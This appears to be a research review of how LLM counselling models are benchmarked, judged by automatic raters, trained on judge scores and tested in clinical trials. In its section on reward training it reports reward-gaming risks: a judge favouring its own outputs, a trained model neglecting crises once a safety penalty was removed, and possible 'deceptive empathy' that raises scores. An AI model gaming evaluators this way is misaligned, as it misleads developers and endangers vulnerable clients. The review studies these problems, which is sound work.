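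All 12 models averaged below 4 out of 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.83, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.68 and GPT-5 scored 3.60. Scores fell considerably when conversations went from 20 to 40 messages, and fell by up to 5% with severely ill patients. One psychologist objected that the counsellor offered four options to a patient with severe depression and little energy. Another wrote that the models produced all the solutions without first asking for the patient's ideas, which was also the main complaint about GPT-4 at Brown. Average scores rose when the team limited the counsellors to a few sentences per message.

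In PsychePass, GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and all six general models finished above the six built for counselling. The exception was empathy, where PsyLLM, a counselling model, was rated above GPT-5.2. The ratings work like those in chess, but they are only good for ranking. By the usual formula, GPT-5.2's 143 points against the bottom model's 44 imply a 64% chance of winning:

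1 / (1 + 10^(−99/400)) = 0.64

GPT-5.2 in fact won 82% of its contests, mostly against much stronger opponents than that, while the bottom model won 5%.

PsychEval is the only one of the five that covers a course of treatment, but its published results describe its own dialogues, and no outside counsellor took part. GPT-5 received a list of CBT skills to use in each session, so a judge that looks for CBT skills will find them. The dialogues scored 9.19 on the CTRS, apparently on a ten-point version, while seven other collections scored between 1.3 and 4.5. The clients' depression scores fall steadily from session to session, which Pan and colleagues present as a sign of authenticity. But case reports in journals tend to describe treatments that worked, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that highly resistant clients are under-represented.

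Three of the five benchmarks are Chinese, so the set appears to cover a wider range of backgrounds than any one benchmark does.

### Agreement with experts, item by item

Automatic judges also score human therapists, which tests the judge better because the sessions are real. In October 2026, Pillai and colleagues had three small open models score recorded CBT sessions with people who had schizophrenia or other psychotic disorders. Experts had rated 30 of these sessions on the 60 yes-or-no items. The set-up the team adopted, which used Qwen3.5 9B, agreed with the experts at a kappa of .46, and the best result for any set-up was .50. The experts agreed with each other at .71.

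The model did best when it handled one category at a time and had to find evidence in the transcript before assigning a label. Even so, about one label in ten changed across three runs on the same sessions. In a separate trial, the model distinguished CBT from supportive conversation, scoring CBT sessions significantly higher on four of five specific skills (all but guided discovery).

The table shows this study's results by category alongside those of *TherapyGym*. The last column gives a correlation for yes-or-no labels, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

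| Item | *TherapyGym*: expert with expert | *TherapyGym*: judge with experts | Pillai and colleagues: model with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | .58 | .30 | .39 |
| Feedback | .76 | .52 | .08 |
| Understanding | .43 | .55 | .26 |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | .42 | .52 | .22 |
| Collaboration | .79 | .67 | .11 |
| Guided Discovery | .54 | not reported | .08 |
| Key Cognitions | .59 | .53 | .40 |
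| Homework | .69 | .59 | .36 |

In real sessions, the model was weakest on feedback, guided discovery and collaboration, and not much better on understanding and interpersonal effectiveness. It did best on social skills training (.57), which is easy to spot because the therapist and client act out a scene. The model had only text, so it had no direct evidence for items such as whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic.

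The *TherapyGym* judge appears to agree with the experts about Understanding better than the experts agree with each other, although the experts' agreement of .43 is based on only 23 conversations and has a margin of error of about .40 either way. Agreement with the experts also depends on which model is the judge. When the team tried o3-mini, its Understanding scores correlated with the experts' at .13, and at −.13 after the team added examples to its prompt.

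Agreement on total scores hides these differences, because errors on separate items can cancel out. Claude and the practitioners gave the 20 untrained Qwen3 conversations almost identical averages over nine items, 0.95 and 0.93 out of 6. But Claude scored each of the two empathy items about a point higher than the practitioners did, and scored Feedback, Pacing and most of the other items lower.

CARE-Bench shows the same pattern. GPT-4o and the psychologists gave the alliance nearly the same average score (3.58 and 3.60 out of 5), but GPT-4o rated the bond higher than they did (3.87 to 3.69) and goals and tasks lower. The psychologists seem to have rated only a sample of the conversations, which may explain part of the difference. Still, two unrelated judges in two languages overrated the warmth of the relationship. CARE-Bench also calls affective empathy a common weakness of the models,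 based on the scores GPT-4o gave for affective (1.61) and cognitive empathy (1.68). That gap is 0.07, but in the psychologists' ratings it is only 0.01.

A judge can also look reliable because the test is easy. The *TherapyGym* judge separated good from bad AnnoMI sessions very well, and the PsychePass judge agreed almost perfectly with two counsellors when comparing a strong model with a weak one. When it compared two strong models, which is the choice developers usually need to make, its kappa with the counsellors fell to about .57, although the counsellors still agreed with each other at .85.

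MindEval's judge did not agree very well with its four psychologists, though it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Its rank correlations with them ranged from .16 to .42. Ignoring ties, the judge and a psychologist would put two random conversations in the same order between 58% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Judges may also favour their own work. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as the judge, GPT-5's rank as a counsellor improved in 72% of conversations, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself slightly lower than Claude had.

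The CTRS has no item for culture, so a judge could match experts on every item and still miss cultural mistakes. A judge and a counsellor trained on similar text may also reflect the same assumptions, so the judge may give the counsellor a high score for challenging a duty that the client endorses. To detect this, researchers would have to add an item for culture, have people who know the client's culture score it, and report the judge's agreement with them on that item separately.

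### Training a counsellor on the judge's scores

Developers can use a judge's scores to train a counsellor as well as to test one, and then the judge's errors can become the counsellor's habits. The *TherapyGym* team had Qwen3 4B hold 17,920 conversations with simulated clients, at a cost of about $700. After each group of conversations, the training made the model more likely to write as it had in the higher-scoring ones. The reward was:

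reward = sum of nine item scores, each divided by 6 − 0.1 for each safety failure

The team's experts agreed too little about Guided Discovery and Application of Techniques, so the team left both out of the reward. These skills are central to CBT and were the hardest to judge.

In blinded ratings by the two practitioners, the average item score rose from 0.9 to 3.4 out of 6, and an outside clinician's ratings of 20 sessions showed an even larger gain. The judge's score for Guided Discovery rose from 0.6 to 4.5, although the model was not rewarded for it. The gains also held with two other client simulators. When the team tried to fool the judge by padding old conversations or inserting CBT terms into them, the scores fell slightly, so the model did not improve just by using longer replies or more jargon.

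The safety results show how training can go wrong. When the team removed the penalty for safety failures, the trained model neglected a crisis in 70% of test conversations, compared with 10% with the penalty and 60% before any training. Its CTRS scores were still far above those of the untrained model, so a developer who looked only at CBT skill would have seen a success. Even with the penalty, the formula as printed makes a missed crisis cost less than a single point on Homework. (Elsewhere the paper describes the reward as an average, in which case a missed crisis would cost about as much as five points spread over the nine items.)

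Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the results of their contests. They report that its win rate on empathy rose from 31% to 82% after training, but the trained model did worse than the original on crisis handling, suggestions and ethics. They explain that it gives less direct advice, which they consider acceptable in counselling. The Brown psychologists, however, wanted GPT-4 to directly advise people at risk of suicide to call a crisis line.

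A judge that overrates warmth is a particular problem for empathy. The description of a 6 on Interpersonal Effectiveness includes genuineness, so a model trained on that item gets a higher reward when its wording sounds sincere. It gets no similar reward for finding out what the client has left unsaid, especially if its practice clients leave little unsaid. The training could then produce more of what Iftikhar and colleagues call deceptive empathy, and this would raise the model's scores.

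## What clients report and whether they improve

Only trials with clients can test whether clients feel understood or get better. A high score from a rater or an automatic judge does not establish either. Trial results are easier to interpret with some idea of how much a human therapist's empathy and skill matter.

### What predicts improvement in human therapy

Elliott and colleagues' updated analysis found a correlation of .28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome, the same as Flückiger found for the alliance. Empathy and the alliance therefore each account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

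Skill in delivering the therapy predicts outcomes less well. *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies of CBT and other therapies and found correlations with outcome of .07 for competence and .02 for adherence. Neither was distinguishable from zero, though competence mattered more in studies of depression. The 2.2-point CTRS difference between Herbener and colleagues' chatbot and human therapists may therefore make no difference to clients. But therapists in such studies have usually had similar training, so we can infer little from the weak correlation about a counsellor who is far less competent than any of them.

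None of these correlations shows that empathy causes improvement. If Ruth's manager apologises on Monday, Ruth will arrive at Tuesday's session in a better mood, talk more freely and probably find her therapist warmer. Her improvement would then have raised the empathy score. People who trust others easily may both rate their therapists highly and recover faster.

Studies that follow the same client from session to session provide stronger evidence of causation. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, cite research in which a rise in a patient's therapeutic alliance predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, even after allowing for earlier improvement. Other studies they cite found that alliance and symptoms influence each other. A stronger test would randomly assign clients to a warmer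 or a cooler counsellor. Human counsellors cannot easily reduce their warmth without changing anything else, but a researcher could attempt this with an LLM by changing a few lines of the prompt.

Even if the whole correlation is causal, the effect of a moderate gap in empathy would be small. A counsellor half a standard deviation less empathic than another would leave clients worse off by 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a trial needs about

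2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.14² = 800 people in each group.

With 88 people per group, as in the Stockholm comparison below, the chance is about 15%. Finding no significant difference between AI and human support is therefore weak evidence that empathy gaps don't matter.

### Therabot and the waiting list

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested Therabot, an LLM that a team at Dartmouth College had fine-tuned on therapy dialogues selected by experts. They recruited 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, with a range of 1 to 1,557.

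National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports depression results on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports this as a 51% reduction in symptoms. People on the waiting list improved more than half as much, so the difference between the groups is a better measure of what Therabot added. That difference was statistically significant, as were the differences for anxiety (d = 0.79 at eight weeks) and concerns about weight (d = 0.63).

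Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and contacted participants 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Therabot must have answered roughly 27,000 messages, so staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. This rate is low, but it covers only replies that staff thought unacceptable, so it would not include one that was generic or missed what the client was hinting at. The trial tested a chatbot supervised by a clinical team, and Michael Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

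Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial cannot establish this, because no human therapist treated anyone in it. Therabot lowered depression scores by 7.93 points in eight weeks, but a therapist might have lowered the same participants' scores by 12 points, or by six. Comparing Therabot with therapists in other studies would have the same weaknesses as Herbener and colleagues' indirect comparison.

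A waiting list also makes a treatment look better than a more active comparison would. Everyone in the trial knew which group they were in, and the Therabot users had daily prompts and reason to expect improvement. Heinz and colleagues call for future trials to include an active comparison group and in-person therapy of similar length.

### AI and human feedback in an online programme

Hlynsson and colleagues at Stockholm University included human therapists in their trial, which randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups worked through the same nine-week online CBT programme, and the sixth was a waiting-list group. Participants in four of the treatment groups sent in their homework and got written feedback about once a week. ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the trial's registry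 entry, lists the length of each feedback message as about 200 to 350 words.

An OpenAI model drafted the feedback for two of the feedback groups. The paper lists the model as o4 in the first weeks and GPT-5.1 after that. A licensed psychologist checked every draft and changed none. Thirteen therapists, ten of them psychology students in their final term of clinical training, wrote the feedback for the other two groups. In each pair of groups, the researchers told one group the truth about who wrote its feedback and misled the other.

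| | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety at the start (0 to 68) | 39.9 | 40.4 |
| Social anxiety after treatment | 28.2 | 24.2 |
| People assigned | 88 | 88 |
| People with a score after treatment | 48 | 48 |

The four-point gap in the final scores is based only on people who filled in the last questionnaire. In the main analysis, which also uses the weekly scores of those who stopped answering, the AI groups are 1.15 points behind human feedback. The 95% interval runs from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse.

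The trial aimed to show that AI feedback is non-inferior to human feedback, meaning not worse by more than a set margin, here 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points. The whole interval had to lie below that margin. It did not, so the trial failed to show non-inferiority, but it did not show that AI feedback is worse either. A second analysis gives a 79% probability that the true difference is within 3.32 points in either direction, and a 17% probability that AI feedback is worse by more than that. The team planned for 480 participants but stopped early, which left the trial with only a 50% to 60% chance of showing non-inferiority.

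A bigger difficulty is that people who did the programme with no feedback finished at 24.4, slightly better than the average of 26.2 for the four feedback groups. If feedback from anyone makes little difference, AI and human feedback will lead to about equal scores however much they differ in quality. Only 20 of the 44 people in the no-feedback group gave a final score, so the trial could have missed a real benefit of feedback, and Hlynsson and colleagues cite earlier research in which human guidance helped a little. The trial does clearly show that the programme works, because people who took it ended 13.6 points below those who waited.

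Before the groups were formed, 74% of the people who rated both options found the treatment more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback. Later telling participants that a human or an AI had written the feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms or on the alliance, but this result is weakened because many did not believe what they were told. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), the average rating was 46.5 among those told "human" and 26.5 among those told "AI".

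In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), Per Carlbring, who led the study, recalls that some clients who received AI feedback wrote back that no one had ever understood them so well and that the therapist had chosen the right profession. These are anecdotes, and Carlbring has received honoraria from OpenAI within the past three years. But they show that clients can perceive strong empathy in a model's words, at least when they think a person wrote them.

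Giving weekly feedback is very different from running a live session. The human-written programme had already chosen the topic and technique, and the client had already written down the troubling thoughts in the homework. The model did not have to set an agenda, draw out a thought the client was reluctant to mention, or respond on the spot to someone who disagreed. Raters of full sessions found LLMs weakest at tasks of this kind. The trial is consistent with Lamm's finding that Llama 3.1 matched psychologists at writing messages for internet-based CBT, but it gives little reason to revise the results for full sessions.

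### Trials in which the AI leads the conversation

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared live conversations using the design that Cordos described, in which both counsellors are presented as AI. For four weeks, ninety young adults in China with mild to severe anxiety talked with a chatbot running GPT-3.5-Turbo, talked with a peer counsellor, or received no treatment. The ten peer counsellors were undergraduates who had completed three months of training and selection. They and the chatbot followed the same CBT guidelines, with no fixed plan for each session.

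Anxiety fell in both treatment groups, but neither did significantly better than the group without treatment. When the researchers counted only people who completed the study, the human-led group seemed to benefit. With 30 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so the result for symptoms is close to uninformative.

Clients' own judgements differed more clearly. Those who had talked to GPT-3.5-Turbo reported significantly less benefit than those who had talked to a person. In interviews and comments, participants valued the AI for being accessible and consistent, and described the human counselling as more flexible, more personal, more emotionally supportive and better for exploring a problem in depth. Professional raters have criticised chatbots in much the same way. Both counsellors were labelled as AI, so a general preference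 for humans cannot easily explain the difference. Low expectations might explain part of it, since an ordinary human reply may seem remarkable to someone who thinks a chatbot wrote it.

This is the best evidence so far that clients notice the gap, but it comes from a small trial of a very old model and is an exploratory analysis of part of a larger project. The dates are also confusing, because Huang and colleagues say they settled the criteria for choosing this subsample in April 2024, after the project's initial data collection, but that the trial ran from August to October 2024.

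The results of the Stockholm and Chinese trials hardly conflict, because the trials differ in so many ways. In Stockholm, a model (GPT-5.1 for most of the trial) wrote weekly messages that a psychologist checked, while in the Chinese trial GPT-3.5-Turbo held whole conversations. Repeating the Chinese trial with GPT-5.1 would show whether newer models have closed the gap that clients noticed.

A much larger trial, reported in ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, gave 995 distressed university students a conversational AI, group therapy or a place on a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety scores had fallen 2.17 points further with the AI than with group therapy, and 2.15 points further than on the waiting list. These figures imply that group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. The AI therefore outperformed a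 human treatment that was not working for anxiety, which is weak evidence of how it would compare with a good individual therapist. On depression, the AI and group therapy had similar results.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from 977 students in the same three kinds of group. The researchers describe the human-led treatment as integrative group therapy, which is not standard CBT. The two reports may well describe the same trial, so counting them as independent confirmation would be wrong.

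Trials like these are a small part of the research. Johnson (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, searched for studies of general-purpose LLMs up to March 2026 and found 66. Of these, 37 used vignettes or simulations, and only seven collected new data from live use. Ten studies concerned support for treatment. Four of those were prospective, but two tested tools for training helpers, and the other two collected users' ratings with no comparison group.

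Johnson's meta-analysis pools only results on how accurately GPT models screen for conditions such as depression, because there were too few comparable studies to pool results on whether clients improve. The review also excluded fine-tuned systems such as Therabot. Johnson rates the certainty of the evidence as low for every use except documentation and monitoring. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, object that earlier reviews of chatbots often combined different comparison groups. An average effect across comparisons with waiting lists and active treatments cannot measure the gap between AI and human therapists.

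### What an alliance score for a machine means

Users gave Therabot an average of 3.59 out of 5 on the Working Alliance Inventory, a score that Heinz and colleagues describe as comparable to outpatient psychotherapy. Taken at face value, this suggests that clients don't feel the lack of empathy that observers report.

An older result casts doubt on that interpretation. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave the same inventory to 1,205 users of Wysa, a scripted chatbot, within five days of their installing the app. The average score was 3.64. Some of the researchers worked for Wysa. If a scripted chatbot scores as high after a few days as an LLM does after weeks of use, the score is probably not very sensitive to how well a counsellor understands the client.

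Wysa scored 3.98 for the bond. The short form of the inventory has equal numbers of items for bond, goals and tasks, so the other two parts must have averaged about 3.5. Users gave the software its highest scores on the items that assume it has feelings. They may judge an app by a different standard on those items, so that a 4 means it seemed friendly for a chatbot. They may also be reporting relief at not being judged, which is a benefit but not the same as being understood. Jacobson thinks the lack of judgement made Therabot's users comfortable.

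Random assignment avoids some of these problems. In the Stockholm trial, clients rated the alliance every week on the same questionnaire, and their ratings did not differ detectably by who wrote the feedback or by who they were told had written it. This is better evidence than comparing Therabot's score with scores from other studies, though the clients were rating someone who wrote to them only about once a week.

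A good alliance with an AI does not guarantee a good result. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a 2026 trial that shares several researchers with the Stockholm study, 102 adults with social anxiety spent four weeks in AI-delivered CBT, in AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy or on a waiting list. In both therapy groups, participants formed an alliance with the AI early, and it stayed stable. But the CBT group did not improve significantly more than the waiting-list group, either after treatment (d = 0.18) or a month later (d = 0.51).

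Other trials do link alliance with improvement. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) found that students who perceived a stronger alliance with the AI improved more, with a standardised coefficient of 0.58. This is not directly comparable with the .28 found in human therapy, because the figures come from different kinds of analysis. Students may also have thought better of the app because they felt better. Hlynsson and colleagues examined which change came first. Among 86 people who received feedback, a stronger alliance in one phase of treatment predicted slightly lower anxiety in the next, while lower anxiety did not predict a stronger alliance. The standardised coefficient was only 0.07, and the researchers say the result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

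### Dropout, harms and cultural groups

Clients who feel misunderstood may leave, so dropout could reveal a gap that doesn't show in the scores of those who stay. In the Stockholm trial, 40 of the 88 people in each arm gave no final score, so these figures don't suggest that AI feedback drove people away. However, a missing questionnaire doesn't necessarily mean that someone left the programme. In the Therabot trial, only seven of the 210 people withdrew or were lost to follow-up.

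Dropout can be high even when the alternative is to wait. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, a trial of Wysa with patients waiting for therapy in the British health service, 30 of the 76 participants dropped out. In a Hong Kong pilot, *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, all 62 people assigned to the chatbot completed both questionnaires, compared with 41 of the 62 assigned to the hotline. Neither trial compared an AI with a therapist.

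Fewer studies report on harm. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) reviewed 14 studies, mostly of chatbots that predate LLMs. Its table lists safety as "not reported" for every study except the one on Therabot, and alliance as "not reported" for 12 of the 14.

In the newer trials, researchers asked participants about negative effects. Participants in Stockholm reported an average of 4.4 negative effects with AI feedback and 3.7 with human feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common was increased anxiety, which is normal when treatment involves facing one's fears. Researchers in the Stockholm and Chinese trials attributed no serious adverse events to the treatment. But only 88 people received AI feedback, so a serious harm that affects up to about 3% of clients could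 have occurred in none of them by chance.

Both trials also excluded the people most likely to come to harm. The Stockholm team turned away applicants with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, and Huang and colleagues excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* makes the same point about chatbot trials in general, which mostly cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety. In the Brown study, GPT-4 abruptly ended the sessions of two clients. Few clients like them would have been accepted into these trials.

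These sources don't break down results by cultural group. The Stockholm paper describes participants' age, gender, education and occupation, but not their ethnicity, religion or country of birth, and all participants had to read and write Swedish. About 53% of the people in the Therabot trial were non-Hispanic White, but neither Dartmouth's account nor National Elf Service's gives separate results for other groups. Splitting the remaining 47% by ethnicity and diagnosis would leave groups too small to compare. Huang and colleagues recruited only Chinese speakers, mainly through university networks.

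The Stockholm and Chinese researchers also did not ask clients whether the counsellor had understood their background, which the Cultural Humility Scale measures. To protect privacy, the Stockholm team removed sensitive demographic details from the homework answers it sent to the model. The AI could therefore take a client's culture into account only if the client had happened to write about it.
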